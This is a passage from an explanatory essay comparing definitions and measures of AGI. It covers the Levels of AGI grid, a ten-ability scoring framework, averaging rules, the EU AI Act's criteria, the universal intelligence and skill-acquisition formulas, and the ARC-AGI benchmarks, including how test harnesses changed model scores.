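At levels 2 to 4, a system is compared with people who have the skill, so its Go would be measured against Go players, not everyone. The grid rates performance and generality separately, so "how advanced is it?" has no single answer. AlphaZero is at the top level of performance but is narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only at the first level, because it did many things about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better.

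Morris and her colleagues chose to define levels of AGI by what a system can do rather than how it does it. They left out physical tasks, and a system can reach a level before anyone uses it. To reach a level, a general system must meet the standard on most cognitive tasks, and it can be far better than that on some.

The weak point is that the paper doesn't specify which tasks to use. Scientific American points out this gap, and notes that the paper also doesn't say how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one or how to measure human skill for comparison. Morris called choosing the right tasks "an active area of research".

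How an evaluator divides up the tasks can change a system's grade. Suppose an evaluator lists ten cognitive tasks, and a model matches the median skilled adult on six of them. That is most of the list, so the model is "competent". A second evaluator otherwise agrees but counts remembering, one of the four tasks the model fails, as five tasks, such as remembering faces and remembering instructions. The same model now does well on only six of fourteen tasks and drops back to "emerging". The models of late 2026 are far better than those in the table, but nobody can tell from the paper alone whether they have become "competent", because that depends on the list of tasks.

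### The typical person and the best person

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel and co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for one that can also do the exceptional things, such as composing great music or making a major scientific discovery.

Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, uses the higher threshold, by which AGI means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the most creative people. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Hassabis said he would be convinced by a system that worked out a theory like Einstein's from the physics known beforehand, or that invented a game as deep and elegant as Go. AlphaGo's move against Lee Sedol that no expert would have expected helped make it famous, but it would not meet this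 standard.

A system can meet one definition but not the other. If an AI could do nearly every office job as well as the people who do it now, but had never had an important original idea, Legg would probably call it minimal AGI, while Hassabis would not call it AGI at all. No living person meets Hassabis's standard either, since no one has the abilities of both a great physicist and a great game designer.

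The opposite case is a problem for Legg's version. An AI might solve research problems in mathematics that almost no one else can, but be unable to find its way round an unfamiliar building on video, which most people do easily. It would not qualify as minimal AGI, even if it had already changed mathematics.

Legg suggests testing whether a system is a minimal AGI by first giving it a large collection of tasks that people can typically do. If it passes, a team spends months looking for an ordinary cognitive task that it fails. If they can't find one, the system qualifies. The second stage means nobody has to list every task in advance, but the result depends on how hard the team looks and whom it regards as typical.

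### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues do give a list. They define an AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Marcus, the critic of AlphaZero, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

To decide what counts as a cognitive ability, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on test performance. If people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. Factor analysis, a statistical method, groups tests this way, and most major individual intelligence tests now follow the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it into ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and count a system that scores 100% as an AGI.

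| Ability | An example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | finding the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | solving a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | holding a short list in mind and reordering it | 2% | 4% |
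| Long-term memory storage | recalling a conversation from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil, and not making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | recognising a shape after turning it round | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | telling whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | copying text or reacting to a signal quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

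The framework is a set of instructions for testing rather than a fixed benchmark. Anyone can try the tasks on a model, grade the answers by hand and add better tests that have come out since. Adding newer tests makes it harder for the framework to go out of date, but because the grading is done by hand, two graders may give different scores.

The definition leaves out physical skills, most specialised professional knowledge and any estimate of economic effects, and its examples are in English. The phrase "well-educated adult" is also slightly misleading, because a score of 100% requires mastery of everything on the list, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is more than having a college degree.

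Hendrycks and colleagues are unusually strict about workarounds. A model with no lasting memory can reread a very long transcript each time, and a model that misremembers facts can search the web. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality, since rereading takes a lot of computation and breaks down when a task builds up weeks of material. *Levels of AGI*, by contrast, counts only results. Someone hiring an assistant may not care whether it remembers last week's meeting or reads its notes, as long as it gets the details right. But if there are too many notes to reread, the results will suffer too.

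GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since then, so 57% is a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. There seems to be no newer official score. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026.

According to the subtitle of *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), the score is a sign that "we're already halfway to AGI", and mostly ordinary research and engineering will cover the rest. Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When the article was reposted, he said that newer models had made him more confident of this. "Halfway" needs care because the first 57 points may have been the easy ones, and GPT-5 had made no progress on long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues call perhaps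 the most significant bottleneck.

### Averages, minimums and uneven systems

A single total hides how uneven a system is. Take a system that scores 100 in five of the ten abilities and 0 in the other five. Its average is

(5 × 100 + 5 × 0) / 10 = 50

Under a minimum rule, a system's score is that of its weakest ability, which here is 0. A second system that scores 50 in every ability gets 50 under both rules. The average therefore gives the two systems the same score, although the first excels at half of the abilities and fails at the rest, while the second is mediocre at all of them.

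Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula that covers both rules and everything between them:

score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, and p sets how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. With p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak abilities pull the result down more. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score.

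With p = 0.5, for example, the uneven system's five scores of 100 become their square roots, 10, and its zeros stay at 0. These average 5, and squaring that gives 25. The table also includes a third system, which is like the first except that it scores 10 in its weak abilities.

| Rule | Five at 100, five at 0 | Five at 100, five at 10 | All ten at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 50 | 55 | 50 |
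| p = 0.5 | 25 | 43 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 32 | 50 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 18 | 50 |
| Minimum | 0 | 10 | 50 |

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that an average can mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory storage, and so would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities along with the total.

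Fourati applied the stricter rules to the published scores from a version of the paper in which GPT-5's total was 58%. That total drops to 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. Fourati also averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives single scores of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The published result matches a replacement value of one millionth of full marks. With one thousandth, the same scores would give about 31%. Fourati also observes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on some hard reasoning benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because percentages on different tests don't mean the same thing.

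The minimum rule has worse problems. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0 under it, so it doesn't measure any of the progress between them. It would also give a blind professor a 0, because one of the ten abilities is visual processing. Even the average would cap the professor's score at 90%, short of the 100% that counts as AGI, and most people would not want a test of general intelligence to fail someone for being blind.

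The right rule depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Good notes make up for some forgetfulness, so a system that is weak at storing memories may still be able to manage a project. But skill at mathematics won't help a system drive a car if it can't see. A fair rule would probably vary with the kind of work, which a single value of p can't do.

### A legal definition without a human standard

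The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models" without mentioning AGI or comparing the models with people. To qualify, a model must display "significant generality", be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, and be suitable for use in many other products. The Act doesn't specify how well a model must perform a task to be considered competent.

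Lawyers and companies need a more precise test, and in 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from text. This is a low bar for today's developers, since GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took roughly three times as much computation. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model could pose large-scale risks, so it imposes extra duties.

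The guidelines also give examples of models that don't count even though they were trained with more than enough computation. One is a model made specifically for playing chess or video games, so AlphaZero would be outside the definition however much computation DeepMind used to train it.

The guidelines treat an image generator as general-purpose because it can make pictures for an advertisement, a textbook or a film, even if it can't answer questions about them. Few people would call it a general AI. The computing threshold is also only a proxy for breadth. As training methods become more efficient, a model below the threshold may be able to do more than an older one above it.

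These are reasonable compromises for a law, since its purpose is to decide which companies must document and test their models, and it doesn't need to fit every definition of AGI to do that. Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Pei Wang, who thinks a regulation fitting all the definitions is "simply impossible".

### Who picks the tasks

The best argument for defining AGI by performance is that other people can check the result. People could establish that AlphaZero beat Stockfish without understanding AlphaZero's network. DeepMind could also answer critics of the first match by playing another under different conditions, though no match could have settled whether AlphaZero really understands chess.

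A system's performance also matters more to its practical effects than its inner workings do. If a system can do most of an accountant's job, it threatens accountants' jobs whether or not it is intelligent. Test results are a weaker guide to these effects than performance on real work, though. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Science News that passing a professional exam is little guarantee of expert performance in messy real conditions. According to the same article, people often have to work out what the problem is and whether it can be solved, and a system that can do a task may still be too expensive to use for it.

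The main objection is that the choice of tasks affects whether a system counts as AGI. Based on its published scores, GPT-5 would score 97%, which is nearly AGI, if only general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, but 40% if only the other seven abilities did. Hernández-Orallo's formula has the same problem, because its result depends on the choice of M, the set of problems, and p, the weight given to each.

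Taking the list from psychology helps, since the psychologists weren't trying to prove anything about AI. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the independently developed theory from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight them and where to set the pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues made those decisions, and the paper argues that such choices need to be disclosed. Hendrycks and colleagues do say that other weights could be reasonable.

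The theory may also leave out some abilities. Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how people differ, so it has difficulty detecting one that nearly everyone has to the same degree. For instance, almost everyone learns a first language in childhood, and a list based on differences between adults might miss much of what makes that possible.

Under the old contract, OpenAI could have gained from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. Both companies employ people who are well qualified to judge what AI can do, but neither company would have been neutral, which is presumably why they agreed on a panel.

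The objection is weaker against comparisons than against thresholds. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. We can often tell whether AI is becoming more general without choosing weights. But AGI is a threshold, and a system can be above it on one reasonable list of abilities and below it on another.

A published list of abilities also gives developers something to train for. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword the questions, which should expose a model that has memorised the answers. But rewording wouldn't reveal that developers had trained a system separately on each of the ten abilities, and such a system might be no better than before at learning an eleventh. Chollet's measure, which scores how efficiently a system learns, is meant to address this problem.

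## AGI defined by how well a system learns

Shane Legg tried to define intelligence without a hand-picked list of tasks long before he co-wrote *Levels of AGI*. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Marcus Hutter defined it by performance across every task a computer could simulate.

Chollet recounts that Legg and Hutter condensed about 70 of other people's definitions of intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts and gets feedback, such as a person, an animal or a program. Chollet finds two separate ideas in the sentence: skill, which an agent needs to achieve goals, and adaptation, which it needs to cope with a wide range of environments because it can't have prepared for all of them.

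### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment, meaning a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A maze can be an environment, and so can chess against a particular opponent. The sum runs over every environment a computer could run, and there are infinitely many.
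- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. The total can never exceed 1, so no single environment swamps the others.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count most.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

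This is the same kind of weighted sum as Hernández-Orallo's Φ, but it settles the two choices that Φ leaves open. It includes every computable problem, and it weights each one by its complexity rather than by someone's opinion of its importance. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to work that out from what it observes and which actions earn rewards.

A toy version needs only three environments. In each one the agent presses one of two buttons 100 times, and every correct press pays 0.01. One agent, the presser, always presses left. The other, the learner, experiments and looks for a pattern. (The program lengths are invented, and real ones would be longer.)

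| Environment | Bits | Weight | Presser's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| The paying button alternates | 3 | 1/8 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The paying button follows a long, irregular cycle | 5 | 1/32 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The presser scores 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.5 + 1/32 × 0.5 = 0.328, and the learner scores 0.369, out of a possible 0.406. The learner does slightly worse than the presser in the easiest environment, because its experiments waste a few presses, but it gains more than that in the other two.

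The weights fall so fast that complicated tasks hardly count. Even very small chess programs need a few hundred bytes, or more than 2,000 bits, so chess would get a weight of less than 2^(−2000) unless the computer used for the measurement were built around chess. An agent that had mastered only chess, like AlphaZero's trained chess network, would add almost nothing to its score by playing chess well.

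Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, partly because it covers infinitely many environments and partly because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that produces each one. To be sure that a program is the shortest, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all the ones that do. Running the candidates for longer improves the estimate of K, but you can never know how close the estimate is.

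Legg and Veness built a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated random programs in a tiny programming language, ran each as an environment and averaged the agent's rewards. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so the average already gives shorter programs more weight.

They still had to pick a programming language, and this is the more serious problem. A program's length depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Suppose that on another machine the three environments in the table take 1, 5 and 6 bits. The weights become 1/2, 1/32 and 1/64. The presser, which never learns anything, then scores 0.523 and the learner 0.513, so the presser counts as more intelligent.

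A theorem shows that switching machines changes the length of any program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. That difference hardly matters for very long programs, but short programs carry nearly all the weight, and a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 2^100. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that for any agent a computer could run, however stupid, some reference machine gives it almost the maximum score. So although the formula was supposed to remove the choice of tasks, choosing a machine has much the same effect.

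Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) credits them with tying intelligence to decisions across many environments, but rejects this justification. The criticism seems right, because the razor is advice for choosing between explanations, and it doesn't follow that doing well in simple environments is a bigger part of intelligence. Still, the weights have to shrink somehow, since a sum over infinitely many environments with equal weights has no finite value.

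### How to buy skill

The formula also doesn't account for how an agent acquired its abilities. An agent would score very well with little learning if its designers had programmed in the answers for the few thousand simplest environments.

Chollet's account centres on the argument that developers can give a system any level of skill at a task if they have unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Deep Blue is an example of skill from built-in knowledge. Training data works because a system that has seen enough examples will rarely meet a situation far from all of them, so it can get by on something close to looking up the nearest match. Its skill at the task it practised then shows little about whether it could handle another.

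His example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI opened it to the public, it won over 99% of its games, but some players quickly found strategies that beat it repeatedly. It had no way to adjust, whereas a human team with a fraction of that practice would have done so by the next match.

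Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some detail, his formula is

intelligence = average over a set of tasks of [ skill × difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Skill is how well the system performs after training, weighted by how much the task matters. The other three quantities are fractions of a solution. Priors are the part the system had before training, experience is the part it gained from training, and difficulty is the part the training material doesn't provide. Chollet's full version also averages over the different courses of training that could bring a system to the same skill.

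Suppose three systems play the same card game equally well, each with a skill of 1, and the difficulty is 0.6 for all of them. The first has priors of 0.1 and needed experience worth 0.2, so its score is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second has the same priors but needed experience worth 0.5, so its score is 1. The third system's designers wrote in most of the strategy beforehand, so its priors are 0.9, its experience is 0.1 and its score is 0.6. If the training had covered every situation that could come up in a game, the difficulty would be 0, and so would every score.

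### The learner and the program it produces

Chollet separates two things that usually share a name: the intelligent system, which learns, and the skill program it produces, which does the task. During training, the intelligent system produces a skill program, updates itself based on the results, and then produces a better one. Only the last skill program takes part in the test.

In AlphaZero's case the intelligent system is the training method: the untrained network, the search, the self-play and the rule for adjusting the weights. The trained chess network, together with the search that uses it to pick moves, is a skill program. DeepMind ran the training method three times, producing one skill program each for chess, shogi and Go. Results such as the 155 wins against Stockfish measure the skill of one of these programs. They don't measure the intelligence of the training method, which also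 depends on the 44 million games of practice and on the rules and search that people supplied.

The program that had mastered Go had finished learning, so the popular story that it went on to learn chess is wrong.

The distinction also bears on the writer Pamela McCorduck's complaint, which Chollet cites, that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, critics said it wasn't really thinking. Chollet thinks the critics had noticed that the intelligence was the researchers' rather than the machine's, as with Deep Blue, and were not simply changing their standard. In his view, no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire a broad range of skills.

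Taken literally, though, Chollet's formula leads to the strange conclusion that any learner that knows the rules of chess, AlphaZero or a person, already has nearly the whole solution among its priors. The formula measures how much of the solution a system lacks by the length of the shortest program that would supply the rest, and it ignores how long that program would take to run. A short program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end, but it would need far longer than the age of the universe. Chollet treats computing time and energy as separate kinds of efficiency, but they are most of what makes chess hard.

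### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet's formula is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, since it relies on the same notion of complexity. For practical use, he proposed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task gives a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and the system has to work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to delete everything except the largest shape, or to let the objects fall as if under gravity. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes grids of at most 30×30 cells, a palette of ten colours, and usually two to six examples per task.

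The design tries to control each part of the formula. Every system gets the same few examples, so experience is equal. To equalise priors, the tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood, such as the idea of an object, small numbers and simple geometry. This rules out questions about language or history. The rule changes with every task, and the organisers keep the test tasks hidden so that developers can't prepare for them.

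People find the puzzles fairly easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that now runs the tests, two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden tasks of the first version, and between them they solved every one. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the foundation recruited members of the public and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. The phrase "humans score 100%", which appears in most accounts of these tests, means that some people solved each task, not that a typical person solves them all.

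Programs did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on hidden tasks, and 87.5% with far more computation. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format and harder rules. ARC Prize reported a score of 24% for the best entry in that year's competition, where programs have to run offline on limited hardware. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

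Small specialised systems have done surprisingly well on ARC, which is a problem for a test meant to measure generality. Researchers at Cognizant trained a network of only 75 million weights from scratch, using only ARC puzzles. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics chip, and it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. It can't do anything outside the puzzles. The researchers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the system and made more training examples by altering existing ones. In Chollet's terms, the layout is a prior and the added examples are experience, both supplied by the researchers. The same design scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

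### Games without instructions

In March, ARC Prize (2026) launched the third version, ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come with no rules, instructions or stated goal. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a few possible actions. It must experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on harder levels.

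The scoring changed too. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 100%, and with more weight on later levels. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Only actions that change the game count, so a system can think for as long as it likes between moves.

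This is the closest any of the tests has come to Chollet's formula, because an action is a unit of experience. A method that learned the way AlphaZero did would score close to zero. If it took a million actions where a person took 100, it would score 0.000001 per cent.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| What the system gets | a few solved examples | a few solved examples, harder rules | a game with no instructions |
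| Score | share of tasks solved | share of tasks solved | number of actions compared with a person's |
| Best score, late November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The best scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's running table. The rise in the last column took eight months. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. In the spring GPT-5.5 was at 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

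### Why one model got two scores

Both scores are for the same weights on the same hidden games. The difference is in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model sees at each step.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes two faults. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out afresh each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with "compaction", in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth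 as much text.

ARC Prize then began to test models both ways. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" uses the memory features that the model's own developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each setting of how much the model reasons:

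| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

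Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. Constantin also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including Constantin's own, made between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times as high.

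But the headline on Constantin's article goes too far. The adapter holds no knowledge of the games and can't play them. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features in OpenAI's July experiment and got 38.3%, though on the public games rather than the hidden ones. Most of the difference between that and 99.9% must come from the model. A fairer reading is that the standard harness tested two abilities at once, learning a game and writing notes good enough to replace the model's own memory, and Astra was much better at the first.

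People disagree about whether the notes should count. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which provides everything a player needs. The opposing argument is that nobody would test how fast a person learns by wiping their train of thought after every move. Chollet's response to OpenAI's July results, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, follows from his theory. He rules out harnesses that people made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost.

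Other harnesses show why he draws the line there. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that their harness raised Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 to 99% on the public games without changing the models' weights. The harness makes a model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan moves. That is a good way to explore an unfamiliar game, but Zeng and colleagues thought of it, not the models. In an earlier experiment with Duke University, described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

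Astra seems to have needed less of this help. In the standard tests, it invented its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. When ARC Prize also ran it in a harness that let it write and run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one to handle fights, then one to predict where the patrols would go. These are skill programs in Chollet's sense, and Astra was the intelligent system producing them. Astra's network, like AlphaZero's, is fixed after training, but Astra can still learn a new game by working on its notes and code.

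Newer models have closed some of the gap. Both GPT-6 Astra scores below are from ARC Prize's post about the model. For the three newer models, the standard scores are from Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize released on December 4, and the best scores are from the foundation's table.

| Model | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
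| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The models rank differently in the two columns. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100%, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads when every model has the same plain interface.

### A full score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize would call a system an AGI if it could learn every skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. Judging by the games, Astra meets the efficiency condition. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra at maximum effort in the adapter used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. On average it used about half as many. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

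The models may have passed ordinary people earlier than the percentages suggest, because the official score compares a system with a very good first-time player. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. If the hidden games are about as hard, even Astra's 62.7% is above the average tester's score.

The evidence doesn't establish the first half of the definition, "any skill". When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning after Astra's result. The games are small, with fixed rules, no element of chance and a definite way to win, and very little outside games is like that. The foundation describes its tests as measuring the "residual gap" between today's AI and AGI. A low score shows that there is a gap, but a high score shows only that this test can't detect one.

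One objection is that a foundation that keeps writing harder tests will never have to admit that AGI has arrived. The defence is that each version has picked out a weakness that ordinary people didn't share, and that the question will be settled when nobody can find another. (Legg's test for minimal AGI ends in the same way.) That defence may not apply to the next version, ARC-AGI-4, which according to Faisal is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. Many people would do badly at that, and if the public does find the test hard, it will measure something closer to Hassabis's standard than to Chollet's.

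### What a model already knew

Scoring how efficiently a system learns requires a figure for its prior knowledge. This is manageable for AlphaZero, because DeepMind could list what it had built in. But nobody can say how much of a solution was already in the weights of a language model trained on most public text. Keeping the test tasks secret helps only partly, because the training data may include thousands of puzzles of the same kind.

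*ARC Prize 2025* includes evidence that this happens. Models receive the test's grids as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or of which number stands for which colour. Google's Gemini 3 nevertheless used the correct colour names in its reasoning, so it had presumably learned the format from ARC material in its training data. The report concludes that the reasoning of current models still depends on how well their training covered the subject. It appeared before the 2026 models, and ARC-AGI-3, whose games were written by hand for it, was partly an attempt to avoid the problem. But people have published a great many puzzle games, and the models' training data will include text about those too.

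Measured learning efficiency also depends on when counting starts. If it starts with the game, Astra learned each game from about half as many actions as a person. If it starts with training, Astra had also read more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. The longer count is complicated for people too, because an adult has decades of experience and whatever evolution built in. ARC Prize's claim that Astra has matched human efficiency is correct when counting starts with the game, but it doesn't cover what came before.

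Chollet's formula divides by a system's priors, so if two systems pick up a new skill equally fast, the one that knew more to begin with is rated less intelligent. This makes sense as a way to separate learning ability from knowledge, but it counts prior knowledge against a system even though that knowledge makes the system more capable. A surgeon with 20 years' experience, for example, will learn a new operation faster than a student will, and a patient has no reason to discount that advantage because it comes from experience.

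### Why users might not care

People who use a system care whether it does the job. If it needed a billion examples to learn the skill, that was a burden on the developer, but the translation or chess move is just as good. Chollet concedes this for cases where people want the system to do only the exact task specified. A system that learns very efficiently may also be useless until it has learned the task.

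Learning efficiency starts to matter to users when the job changes or examples are scarce. Simon Frieder, who worked with Chen on the winning ARC-AGI-2 entry, argues in the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* that the decisive question for AGI is how efficiently a system learns skills for new kinds of task, not how many tasks it can do after training. For many buyers, that question probably isn't decisive. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays has no reason to ask how many X-rays the developer used, but learning efficiency matters if the hospital installs a new type of scanner and has only forty images from it.

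## Why the definitions disagree and what depends on it

A hospital buying software to read X-rays can decide whether it cares more about the software's current skill or how fast it learns. Someone who announces that AGI has arrived has also made that choice and several others, usually without mentioning them.

### What the disagreement is about

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do a task or only be able to learn it, and by which tasks count. The tasks may be anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do. The OpenAI Charter's definition requires that a system can already do the tasks, and covers only important human work. Chollet's definition is about the ability to learn.

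*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) gives a reason to care about the difference. People don't consider adults unintelligent for failing questions on a subject they have never encountered, so psychologists try to separate what people know from how well they can learn and reason. A test of what a system can do now mixes the two. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the material wasn't in its training data, and the score can't show which.

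The definitions also disagree about which people to compare the system with. Legg's minimal AGI has to match a typical person, while Hassabis's version has to match the best people. Some definitions compare the system with one person, and others compare it with humanity as a whole. Few people can both repair a boiler and draft a merger contract, but humans collectively can do both. A definition based on what "humans" can do may therefore require a single system to match a whole population of specialists.

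It matters as much whether a definition uses an average or a minimum level of ability. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, leaned towards a minimum earlier in 2026. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he expected AGI to be "jagged", meaning much better at some things than others, but with a minimum level high enough for almost any intellectual task done on a computer.

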